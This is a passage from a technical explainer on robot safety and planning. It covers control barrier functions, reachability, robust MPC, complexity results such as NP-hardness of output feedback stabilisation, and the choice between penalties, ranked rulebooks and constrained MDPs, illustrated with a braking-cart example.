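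In 2016, it was an open question how to construct such functions in general when inputs have limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the filter's quadratic program remains feasible for linear systems. One example is a double integrator, a system whose input is acceleration, like the cart.

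The cart illustrates a failure that such conditions must rule out. Suppose the designer forgets the braking formula and builds a barrier from distance alone. Speed changes the distance, and acceleration changes the speed, so the designer has to apply the barrier rule twice. Using a rate constant of 2 each time gives $a\le 4d-4v$, which would be safe for a cart with unlimited braking. But at 2 metres and full speed, this limit lets the cart continue without braking. At 1.75 metres it requires full braking, and an instant later it requires more than the brakes can deliver.

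Even a correct filter checks only the current input. It can keep the cart from hitting a pillar, but it may leave the cart stopped in front of the pillar when a planner would have found a way round.

### Safe sets from reachability

For the cart, the right $h$ comes from the formula for stopping distance. Most robots have no such formula, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives a general definition. It treats safety itself as an optimisation problem:

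$$S(x)=\max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ d\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest violation of a constraint. For each way of controlling the robot, the inner minimum finds the moment when it comes closest to trouble. The outer maximum then picks the control that makes this closest approach as harmless as possible. The largest safe set consists of all states where $S(x)\ge0$. For the cart, the best control is full braking and the closest approach is the point where it comes to rest, so $S=d-v^2/2$, the same function as $h$.

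Where $S$ is smooth, it satisfies a partial differential equation,

$$\min\Big\{\,d(x)-S(x),\ \max_{u\in U}\ \nabla S(x)\cdot f(x,u)\Big\}=0 .$$

Either the robot is at its closest approach now, or the best input keeps $S$ constant. The cart's formula passes this test. When the cart is moving, the first term is $v^2/2$, which is positive, and the second is the maximum of $-v-va$, which is zero and occurs at full braking.

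The definition can also account for disturbances by assuming the worst one at each instant and the robot's best response to it. If an unknown push of up to 0.1 m/s² can act against the brakes, the cart has only 0.9 m/s² of guaranteed braking and needs 2.22 metres to stop from full speed. The resulting set contains exactly the states from which the robot can keep satisfying its constraints, but computing it becomes impractical with more than a handful of state variables.

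### What the proofs assume

Every guarantee so far depends on three conditions: the model is correct, the robot knows its state, and it starts from a state with a feasible plan. Grüne states the first condition in his title, where "nominal" means that the difference between model and machine is small enough to neglect. He also lists the need to know the full state as a disadvantage of MPC, since a real robot must estimate its state from sensor readings.

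Small errors can make the cart crash if its planner leaves no safety margin. If the floor is damp and the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², a cart that starts to brake 2 metres from the wall hits it at 0.9 m/s. If the brakes work perfectly but the sensor overstates the distance by 30 centimetres, the cart hits the wall at nearly 0.8 m/s. Neither failure contradicts a theorem, because an assumption was false in each case.

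Replanning gives some protection against such errors, but only if it is fast enough. Grandia, Farshidian and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots*, explain that the computers on legged robots were too slow for replanning to work well. The protection is not automatic in theory either, because some forms of MPC have no guaranteed robustness, as Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*. Terminal constraints can make this worse. If a state is only just feasible, a small disturbance can leave the controller with no feasible plan.

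If a disturbance pushes the state outside the safe set, $h$ becomes negative and the barrier condition $\dot h\ge-r\,h$ forces $h$ to rise again. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how much of the guarantee remains when the true dynamics differ from the model. This correction does little for the cart, because outside its safe set the condition requires braking harder than 1 m/s², which the brakes can't do. A designer who expects disturbances therefore has to hold some braking in reserve.

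Robust MPC builds such a reserve into the plan. The designer adds an unknown disturbance of limited size to the model and requires the constraints to hold for every disturbance within the limit. The direct version, min-max MPC, searches for one fixed sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints even in the worst case. Grandia and colleagues describe it as overly conservative, because it ignores the corrections the robot will make along the way. For the cart, a constant push of 0.1 m/s² causes a displacement of 0.2 metres in 2 seconds and 5 metres in 10 seconds. A longer horizon therefore makes the plan more conservative, and a 10-second plan would have no room left in a corridor 5 metres long.

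Tube MPC accounts for feedback corrections when planning. The planner computes a nominal path as if there were no disturbance, and a simple feedback rule pulls the robot back towards it. The designer works out in advance how far the robot can stray under this rule. This defines a tube around the path, and the designer tightens the constraints by the width of the tube. If the original constraint is $g(x)\le0$, the planner uses $g(z)+m\le0$, where $z$ is the nominal state and $m$ is the margin.

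Suppose the cart's feedback rule corrects its acceleration by 1 m/s² for each metre of position error and by 2 m/s² for each metre per second of speed error. A push of up to 0.1 m/s² then never moves the cart more than 0.1 metres from its path, however long the plan. The corrections use up to 0.13 m/s² of braking, which leaves 0.87 m/s² for the nominal plan. The cart therefore needs 2.29 metres to stop plus the 0.1-metre margin, or about 2.4 metres. Reachability gave the exact answer of 2.22 metres, so the tube adds less than 20 centimetres and is much easier to calculate.

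The width of the tube depends on the feedback rule, and a rule chosen in advance may suit some parts of a path badly. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, optimise the path and the feedback rule together and recompute the margins as the robot moves. They approximate the dynamics with linear equations around the planned path. They don't formally include the approximation error in the margins, though they say a designer could add it, which would make the plans more cautious.

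## What proofs show about the computing cost of long horizons

A longer horizon solved several problems in the previous section, but the proofs assumed that a computer could find the best plan in time. Whether this is possible depends on how many variables describe the robot, how many steps the plan has, how many either-or choices it contains, and how fast small errors grow. A method that addresses one of these factors often doesn't help with the others.

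### The number of state variables

Bellman's backward computation needs a value for every state, which for the cart meant a table of 2,121 states. A drone has 12 state variables: three for position, three for orientation, and the rate of change of each. With 100 cells per variable, its table has $100^{12}=10^{24}$ cells, and a computer that updated a trillion cells a second would need about 32,000 years for one backward pass. Ten cells per variable would reduce the table to $10^{12}$ entries, which fits on a disk, but in a hall 20 metres long each cell would be 2 metres long, too coarse to show a doorway. Bellman called this exponential growth of the table with the number of state variables the curse of dimensionality. It makes exact reachability computations impractical too, since they fill the same kind of table.

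Designers can sometimes split the problem into smaller ones. If each axis of the drone behaved like a separate cart with its own limits, three tables of 10,000 cells each would be enough. Even one pillar would prevent this split, because avoiding it depends on two axes at once.

Could a cleverer method do without the table? Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that for one broad class of problems the answer is no. The robot has $n$ state variables and $m$ control inputs, all between 0 and 1, and its motion is partly random. An algorithm may ask for the cost of any state and input, and for the probability density of any next state that could follow. It knows only that these functions have no slope steeper than a fixed limit. It must return the value function to within $\varepsilon$, for a discount factor $\gamma$. In the worst case, the number of questions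 it must ask is at least a constant times

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}.$$

The exponent is $2n+m$ because each query about the motion specifies a present state, an input and a next state. The proof divides the space of possible queries into small cubes of side $\delta$. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many cubes unsampled. In those cubes, an adversary can shift a little probability from worse next states to better ones without changing any answer the algorithm has received, so the algorithm returns the same value function for the original and altered problems. The true value functions differ by an amount proportional to $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. If that difference exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the result must be off by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of the two problems.

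For a drone with four rotors the exponent is 28. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by $2^{28}$, or about 268 million.

The horizon enters through $\gamma$, since costs matter for roughly $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Chow and Tsitsiklis also treat systems in which the effect of the starting state fades quickly, and for these the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the bound becomes $1-\gamma$. Suppose the permitted error is a fixed share $\eta$ of the largest possible total cost, which grows in proportion to $H$. The bound is then proportional to $(1/\eta)^{2n+m}$ for these systems and to $(H/\eta)^{2n+m}$ in general, so a longer horizon raises only the general bound. The hard cases in the proof contain regions that the state never leaves, such as a stairwell that a robot falls into and can't climb out of.

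Shorter time steps also increase $H$. If costs 10 seconds away count half as much as present ones, $H$ is about 145 steps with 0.1-second steps and about 1,440 with 0.01-second steps.

At least for forgetful systems, the algorithm in Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so other algorithms can improve on it only by a constant factor. It solves the problem on a coarse grid, uses the result as a first guess on a grid twice as fine, and repeats. With one state variable, each refinement quadruples the work, so all the coarser grids together add only about a third to the work on the finest.

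The theorem requires smoothly spread-out randomness, so it doesn't cover a robot whose motion is exactly predictable. It also concerns the value at all states, while a robot in use needs a good action only for its current state. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989) claimed that the bound also applied to finding a nearly optimal policy. In an erratum, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) conceded that their short argument did not establish this, though they still thought the claim most likely true. They also expected smoother problems to have a smaller exponent.

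Grids are still useful for small systems because they can come with guarantees. In *Symbolic Optimal Control*, Reissig and Rungger (2017) replace the robot with a finite model that allows for every state a disturbance could lead to. They compute a controller with a guaranteed bound on its worst-case cost, and this bound converges to the best achievable cost as the grid becomes finer, even with hard constraints. However, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

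### The number of steps

MPC avoids the table because it plans from a single state. Its plan for the drone has 16 unknowns per step, 12 for the state and four for the inputs. If the problem is convex and the solver uses the order of the steps in time, a longer horizon takes fairly little extra computation.

Take linear dynamics $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$ and a cost of $x_k^\top Qx_k+u_k^\top Ru_k$ per step, where $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ are matrices. This is Kalman's special case. The value function at every step has the form $x^\top P_kx$, and Bellman's equation reduces to a rule for computing each matrix $P_k$ from the one after it:

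$$P_k=Q+A^\top P_{k+1}A-A^\top P_{k+1}B\,(R+B^\top P_{k+1}B)^{-1}B^\top P_{k+1}A .$$

For the drone, the 78 distinct numbers in $P_k$ replace the table of $10^{24}$ cells. Each backward step takes roughly $(n+m)^3$ arithmetic operations, so a horizon of $N$ steps takes about $N(n+m)^3$.

A dense formulation uses the dynamics to write every state in terms of the inputs. That leaves only $Nm$ unknowns, but nearly every input now interacts with every other, because all of them affect the later states. The solver has to factorise a full matrix with $Nm$ rows, which takes about $(Nm)^3/3$ operations. For the drone the counts are:

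| Steps $N$ | Using the time structure | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 | 82,000 | 171,000 |
| 50 | 205,000 | 2.7 million |
| 100 | 410,000 | 21 million |
| 200 | 819,000 | 171 million |

Doubling the horizon doubles the values in the middle column and multiplies those in the right-hand column by eight. By these counts, the dense method is still the better choice for plans of up to about 14 steps, though the exact crossover depends on the implementation.

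Limits on speed or torque add an outer loop. An interior-point method replaces each limit with a penalty that rises steeply as the plan approaches that limit, solves a problem of the kind above, sharpens the penalty and repeats. The proven bound on the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of constraints, so total computation grows at most as $N^{1.5}$. In practice, the number of rounds usually changes little with $N$.

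For a nonlinear robot, each round takes about the same amount of computation, but there is no comparable bound on the number of rounds needed to find the best plan.

### Contacts, routes and other choices

A quadruped has four feet, each either on the ground or off it, so there are 16 possible contact patterns at every planning step. That makes about 1.1 trillion sequences over 10 steps and about $10^{24}$ over 20. Each sequence defines its own continuous optimisation problem.

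Solvers for such problems are designed to discard most sequences without examining them. One common method, branch and bound, first allows a foot to count as partly on the ground. This relaxed problem is easier, and if it is convex, its lowest objective value is a reliable lower limit for every sequence it covers. If that limit exceeds the objective value of a plan already found, the solver drops the whole group. The method finds the true optimum, but it is not guaranteed to finish sooner than a full search.

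A problem can have a large number of options and still be easy to solve. A robot crossing a flat floor with twenty pillars can pass each one on the left or right, which gives about a million combinations. Yet a computer can quickly find the shortest route for a point-sized robot among stationary polygons, because the route runs in straight lines between corners, and the computer needs only the distances between corners with no obstacle between them.

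Canny and Reif (1987), in *New Lower Bound Techniques for Robot Motion Planning Problems*, proved that finding the shortest path for a point among flat-faced solid obstacles in three dimensions is NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many scheduling and logic puzzles, for which decades of attempts have found none. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. In the proof, the obstacles repeatedly split the shortest routes until an exponential number of them encode all the possible answers to a logic puzzle.

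Canny and Reif also proved that planning on a flat floor is NP-hard when the obstacles move and the robot's speed is limited. The timing of each move then matters, as it does for a delivery robot among pedestrians.

When a robot moves imprecisely and may slide along the surfaces it touches, finding commands guaranteed to bring it to its goal takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof doesn't assume that P ≠ NP.

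Reif's earlier *Complexity of the Mover's Problem and Generalizations* (1979) had shown that planning a path for a robot with many joints through fixed obstacles is PSPACE-hard, even when any collision-free path will do. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long that takes. The result applies only when the number of joints can grow without limit. For any fixed number, polynomial-time algorithms exist, but the exponent in their running time rises with the number of joints.

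### Errors that grow with time

A robot can end up far from where its plan predicts, even if the plan is optimal for its model. In many unstable systems, a small error grows as $e^{\lambda t}$. With $\lambda=1$ per second, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 15 centimetres after 5 seconds and 22 metres after 10. A sensor ten times as accurate extends the useful forecast here by only 2.3 seconds.

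The walking robot from the first section is worse, with a growth rate of about 3.1 per second. If the estimate of its position is off by a millimetre and everything else is exact, the forecast is wrong by 26 centimetres after 2 seconds and by 6 metres after 3, by which time a real robot would have fallen. Errors grow much more slowly for the cart, where an error of 1 centimetre per second in its speed adds up to 10 centimetres after 10 seconds.

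The same growth affects solvers that use a shooting method, because a tiny change in the first input has an enormous effect on the last state. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so at a growth rate of 1 per second, rounding errors alone make the result useless once the horizon reaches about 37 seconds. For the walking robot, the limit is about 12 seconds. The search usually becomes unreliable at much shorter horizons.

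Multiple shooting avoids this by cutting the horizon into short pieces. Each piece starts from its own unknown state, and extra equations require the end of one piece to meet the start of the next. With half-second pieces, an error in the walking robot's simulation grows less than fivefold before the next piece begins. The method adds unknowns, but a solver that uses the problem's time structure can handle them with a modest amount of computation.

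Only feedback improves the forecast of the real robot; none of the above does. If a robot measures its state and replans every tenth of a second, an error in its walking grows by about 37 per cent before it can respond, so it can balance for hours even though none of its plans would be accurate for ten seconds. The detail at the far end of a long plan is less useful, since the robot will have to revise it anyway.

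### Collisions between time steps

With time steps of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 centimetres between constraint checks. A plan for a point-sized robot can therefore pass straight through a post 10 centimetres wide if the checks fall 5 centimetres before and after it. An optimiser is fairly likely to find such plans, because passing through the post between checks is faster than going round it and incurs no penalty. A wider robot can't pass all the way through the post undetected, but it may still clip the edge between checks.

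Shortening the steps to 0.04 seconds brings the checks to 8 centimetres apart, but the same horizon then has 2.5 times as many steps. That multiplies the computation by 2.5 for a solver that uses the time structure and by almost 16 for a dense one. If every step also has 16 possible contact patterns, going from 10 steps to 25 raises the number of possible sequences from about $10^{12}$ to about $10^{30}$. Even with the shorter steps, a path can graze the post between two checks without being detected.

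Another remedy is to plan with enlarged obstacles. No point of the path is more than 10 centimetres from the nearest check, so a 10-centimetre margin around the post rules out a collision for any path at that speed. In the planner's model, the post becomes 30 centimetres wide, and a 20-centimetre gap between two posts disappears. The margin can be smaller if the path is nearly straight. An acceleration of 1 m/s² bends the path by only about a millimetre within a step, so a margin of 6.3 centimetres is enough for a round post.

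A planner can also constrain the whole stretch between two checks. Some planners describe each stretch with a curve that stays inside the polygon formed by a few control points. If those points lie in a convex region free of obstacles, so does the curve. The planner must then choose a free region for each stretch, which is again a combinatorial choice. It also rejects some safe curves because their control points fall outside the region.

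Alternatively, the program can check the finished plan closely, add constraints where it finds a collision, and solve again. This keeps the first problem small, but the number of rounds can't be known in advance, which is a drawback for a controller with a deadline. The barrier conditions from the previous section need similar care, since a computer can enforce them only at sampling instants.

### General hardness results

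*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies how hard it is to plan for any robot or other decision-maker that moves at random among a finite list of states. If the current state is always known, the time needed to compute the best policy is polynomial in the number of states, for both finite and infinite horizons. The drone has $10^{24}$ states, though, so even polynomial time can be too long. The paper also shows that using many processors at once probably can't speed up the computation much, except when the motion is deterministic.

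If the robot can only partly observe its state, the finite-horizon problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best action may depend on everything the robot has observed so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that restricting the search to policies with a short description makes the problem easier, though no polynomial-time algorithm is known. For infinite horizons, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a 1999 proof by Madani and colleagues that no algorithm can always decide whether a policy of a required quality exists.

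Discounting makes this result much less restrictive. If each step costs at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, everything after step 690 adds less than 0.1 to a total that can reach 100. A finite calculation can therefore approximate the best value as closely as the designer likes, though it may still be impossible to decide whether that value reaches a given threshold.

Value iteration, the backward computation from the first section, makes one pass per step, so a horizon of a million steps takes a million passes, even though the number takes only 20 binary digits to write down. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2019) proved that there is no general shortcut for very long finite horizons. With the horizon written in binary, finding an optimal policy is EXPTIME-complete, which means it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. The result has little bearing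 on a robot that plans 30 steps ahead, because 30 passes take little time if the table is small enough to store.

Some problems in continuous time are also provably hard. Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake (2012), in *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, studied systems whose equations of motion are polynomials, mostly of degree three. They proved that several basic questions about these systems are strongly NP-hard, which means they stay hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small. These questions include whether the system avoids a given obstacle from every start near its resting point, whether it stays in a given ball forever, and whether a stabilising controller exists.

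The proof for the ball takes only a few lines. Let $p(x)$ be a polynomial in which every term has degree four, and let the state move according to $\dot x=-\nabla p(x)$, always in the direction in which $p$ falls fastest. The squared distance from the centre then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x\|^2=-2\,x\cdot\nabla p(x)=-8\,p(x),$$

because $x\cdot\nabla p(x)=4p(x)$ for such a polynomial. If $p$ is negative anywhere, it is also negative somewhere on the surface of the ball, and the state can escape there. If it is never negative, the state can't escape. Checking the ball is therefore the same task as checking whether $p$ is ever negative, which was already known to be NP-hard.

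Even confirming that a proposed safe set is safe can be intractable when the state has many variables. Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake conclude that no method based on convex optimisation can answer such questions exactly in all cases, unless its optimisation problems grow exponentially in size or P = NP. These methods remain useful because any safety certificate they find is valid, but failure to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

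### The 2026 result on output feedback

*Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, September 2026) reports an answer to a well-known open question about linear systems. A machine follows $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, but its sensors measure only $y=Cx$. The designer wants a fixed matrix $K$ such that the rule $u=Ky$ makes every disturbance die away. When the sensors measure the full state, efficient methods can find such a $K$ or show that none exists. The paper proves that, with partial measurements, deciding whether such a $K$ exists is strongly NP-hard in both continuous and discrete time, even if the machine has a single sensor.

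The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a control problem. A 3SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". The constructed machine has one entry $x_i$ of $K$ for each variable, and stability forces $3x_i^2\ge 1$. Each entry therefore has to be clearly positive, which stands for true, or clearly negative, for false. Stability also forces a score for each clause,

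$$3+2\,(y_1+y_2+y_3),$$

to be at least zero, where each $y$ is the entry for one of the clause's three terms, with its sign reversed if the term is a "not". If all three terms were false, each $y$ would be below $-0.57$ and the score would be negative. A stabilising $K$ therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

According to the paper's declaration on AI use, the researchers found on 2 August 2026 that ChatGPT 5.6 could produce a proof of NP-hardness in a single attempt. That proof was long and hard to verify, and it used techniques they didn't know. They worked with the system to simplify it, proposing approaches, checking the arguments and replacing some with their own. They worked this way on all the paper's results and take responsibility for its content. The final version needs only basic matrix analysis and linear systems theory, which makes it easier to check, but the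 paper is only weeks old.

A second theorem, which does not depend on P ≠ NP, shows that for some machines a stabilising $K$ exists, but every such $K$ contains a number too long to write down in polynomial time. One of these machines has 92 state variables, and one entry of its $K$ must be positive but smaller than $10^{-308}$. No real actuator could apply such a gain, so the example matters more for the theory of algorithms than for hardware.

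The hardness result also does not apply to most practical controllers, because it covers only rules that react to the current measurement with no memory. Most robots first estimate the unmeasured state from past measurements, and a controller that does this can often be designed efficiently if the machine's dynamics are linear.

The form of the controller matters in a similar way for robots that follow a planned path. Linearising the dynamics along the path gives a linear system that changes over time. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding the best linear state feedback for such a system is NP-hard. If the designer instead writes the inputs as linear functions of past disturbances, the problem becomes convex. The system level synthesis that Fang and Chou use is convex in this way. But Minasyan and colleagues also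 prove that each form can control some systems at zero cost for which the other form's cost grows in proportion to the horizon.

### How much worst-case hardness matters

All these theorems concern the worst case. The hard instances in the NP-hardness proofs are mostly logic puzzles encoded as planning problems, and they are unlikely to arise in a warehouse. A robot also does not usually need the exact optimum. For Canny and Reif's shortest-path problem, for example, polynomial-time algorithms can find a path whose length is within any chosen percentage of the shortest.

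Mousa, Schewe and Wojtczak (2017), in *Optimal Control for Multi-Mode Systems with Discrete Costs*, prove a similar result for systems that switch between a few modes, such as a building whose heaters cost money to run and to switch on. Finding the cheapest schedule for one room over a fixed number of hours is NP-complete. But an algorithm can find a schedule whose cost is within any chosen fraction $\rho$ of the lowest, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\rho$. The exact problem becomes easy with an infinite horizon, because only the long-run average cost matters and so the schedule doesn't have to fit exactly into the hours available.

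With several rooms, an exact optimum may not exist. In one example, two quantities start at their lower limits. One mode raises both and costs money. Two free modes each raise one quantity and lower the other, so neither can run until the costly mode has run. Any running time above zero is enough, and a shorter one is always cheaper, so no schedule is the cheapest. If the quantities may go outside their limits by a tiny amount, there is a schedule that uses only the free modes and costs nothing.

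Such a relaxation is harmless for room temperature but not for a wall. A plan that scores 2 per cent worse on the objective is nearly as good as the best one, but a cart that stops 2 centimetres past the wall has hit it. The designer can first move the limit 2 centimetres inwards, so that the relaxed limit coincides with the real one. The approximate plan is then safe if the model is right, but the planner may rule out a narrow passage that the robot could have fitted through.

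## What proofs show about objectives whose best plan is harmful

The guarantees in the last two sections hold for whatever objective the designer writes down. A solver can find the exact optimum of a poor objective, meet every constraint and still produce a plan that does damage. The objective may give the harm the wrong weight or leave it out.

### Weights and limits

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a room by two routes. One passes close to a person and takes 10 seconds, and the other keeps clear and takes 14. The designer minimises travel time plus a penalty of $\rho$ seconds for passing close. The total is then $10+\rho$ for the close route and 14 for the clear one, so the robot keeps clear whenever $\rho$ is above 4. In another building the clear route takes 30 seconds, so the penalty has to exceed 20 to keep the robot clear. A penalty of 10 would therefore be enough in the first building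 but not in the second. With a hard constraint against passing close, the robot would take the clear route in both.

The threshold of 4 is an example of a Lagrange multiplier, the price at which breaking a constraint stops being worthwhile. To find it, add the constraint to the cost at a price $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L(\text{route},\lambda)=\text{time}+\lambda\cdot\text{violation},$$

where the violation is 1 for the close route and 0 for the clear one. The cheapest route at a given price costs $\min(10+\lambda,\,14)$. This is never more than the best time under the hard constraint, because the clear route pays no penalty. It rises with $\lambda$ until $\lambda=4$ and then stays at 14, the constrained optimum.

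The same idea works when the violation is a matter of degree. Suppose the robot must keep 1 metre from people, and each metre of shortfall $s$ saves 4 seconds, so the trip takes $14-4s$ seconds. The multiplier is now 4 seconds per metre, the rate at which the trip would shorten if the designer relaxed the limit. A penalty of $\rho s$ with $\rho$ above 4 removes the shortfall. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a finite weight gives the same plan as the hard constraint. With a squared penalty $\rho s^2$, the best plan still has a shortfall of $2/\rho$ metres, which is 10 centimetres at $\rho=20$ and 1 centimetre at $\rho=200$.

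A soft constraint can have the same effect as a hard one if its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier that arises in any situation the robot encounters. The designer rarely knows that value because it depends on the building and on where people stand.

Choosing a very large penalty weight to be safe has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. With a penalty of 1,000 seconds, a 1 per cent chance that somebody steps out of a doorway adds an expected penalty of 10 seconds. The robot would accept almost any detour shorter than 10 seconds to avoid each doorway.

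A hard limit avoids the tuning but can leave the robot without a plan. If a second person stands in the other corridor, no route is clear and the problem is infeasible. The designer must decide beforehand what the robot does then. Stopping is usually fine for a delivery robot but may be a bad choice for a car on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a way to avoid infeasibility that they developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a Boston company. They replace constraints with rules. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly the outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with priorities between them.

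If the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares outcomes on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Some available outcome is always the least bad, so the planner does not need a concept of infeasibility.

Since the car may have to break a rule, each rule needs a score for how badly it is broken. If any violation of a speed limit scores 1, a planner that has already broken the limit can't improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

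In one rulebook example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but could swerve across a double line. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above staying in lane, the car swerves. If an oncoming car occupies the other lane, both choices end in a collision. A rulebook that puts avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding other collisions then keeps the car in its lane. That ranking is a legal and moral choice, and the formalism provides no justification for it.

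The designer can also leave some priorities open. Suppose a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to give it more room. If the rule against being blocked comes first, both ways of passing beat stopping, but neither beats the other until the designer ranks lane keeping against clearance. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse a strict preference the rulebook already fixed: adding such a priority, adding a new rule at the bottom, and merging two rules of equal rank into a sum with positive weights. A national regulator could therefore extend an international rulebook in these ways without weakening it.

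Ranked rules have the drawback of forbidding trade-offs between ranks. If clearance ranks above time, the robot must take a ten-minute detour to gain a millimetre of clearance. The designer can prevent this by counting any clearance above 1 metre as no violation. The rule then acts as a hard limit whenever some route stays more than 1 metre clear, and if no route does, the robot keeps as much clearance as it can.

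### Limits on average risk

When outcomes are uncertain, a robot often can't rule out a collision and can only make one unlikely. The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which maximises expected reward while expected costs stay under set limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le D_i .$$

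Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, $c_i$ the cost of type $i$ and $D_i$ its limit.

Suppose policy A earns 10 with a risk of 0.2, policy B earns 4 with no risk, and the limit on risk is 0.1. The best choice is to toss a fair coin before each run to choose between them. This earns 7 on average at a risk of exactly 0.1.

No penalty weight makes this mixture the unique optimum. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of risk, A scores $10-0.2\lambda$ and B scores 4. Below $\lambda=30$ the optimiser chooses A, which breaks the limit, and above 30 it chooses B, which gives up 3 units of reward. At exactly 30, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 4.

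A CMDP limit applies to the average risk across runs. Under the mixture, the robot follows A on half of its runs, and anyone nearby then faces twice the stated risk. A designer who wants a risk of at most 0.1 on every run can't use the mixture.

Suppose this designer has a third policy, C, which earns 6 at a risk of 0.1. C is the best single policy that meets the limit. It scores $6-0.1\lambda$, which beats B only when $\lambda$ is below 20 and beats A only when $\lambda$ is above 40. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the designer cannot find C by adjusting the weight.

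### What a single reward can reproduce

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a result that seems at first to contradict this. They consider the Lagrangian, which for the example is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the excess risk. The best score at a given $\lambda$ is

$$\max\big(10-0.1\lambda,\ 4+0.1\lambda\big),$$

which is always at least the constrained optimum. Its smallest value is 7, at $\lambda=30$, and 7 is exactly what the mixture earns. The difference between the two numbers is the duality gap. Their theorem states that the gap is zero in every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, as long as some policy meets all the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition).

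This is surprising because the problem isn't convex. If a designer averages the action probabilities of two policies in every state, the new policy's reward is generally not the average of the two rewards. The proof avoids this difficulty by changing the unknowns.

1. For each policy, record the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. This is its occupation measure.
2. The expected reward and the expected costs are weighted sums over these shares, so they are linear in the occupation measure.
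3. For any two policies, some third policy has an occupation measure halfway between theirs, or at any other point on the line between them.
4. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits. If a limit of 0 allows 4 and a limit of 0.2 allows 10, a limit of 0.1 must allow at least 7.
5. A concave function has a straight line that touches it and never passes below it. The slope of that line is the multiplier, here $6/0.2=30$.

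The result holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$, the resulting occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is $100\,\varepsilon$, so a robot that gives more weight to distant rewards needs a more accurate network to guarantee the same error bound.

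Paternain and colleagues concluded that the constrained and weighted problems were equivalent. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this conclusion in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They consider a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. At each step, a robot in a region can stay there or return to the base, while a robot at the base must go to one of the regions. Choosing each move by a coin toss is optimal because the robot then spends a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

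If the robot is given weights instead of limits, and both regions are worth less than the base, it returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one region is worth more than the base and the other region, the robot stays in that region forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy ties. The correct weights, or multipliers, are the ones that produce this tie, so they can't be used to tell which policy is right. In general, the optimal constrained policies are always among the best policies at the correct weights, but policies that break the limits may be too.

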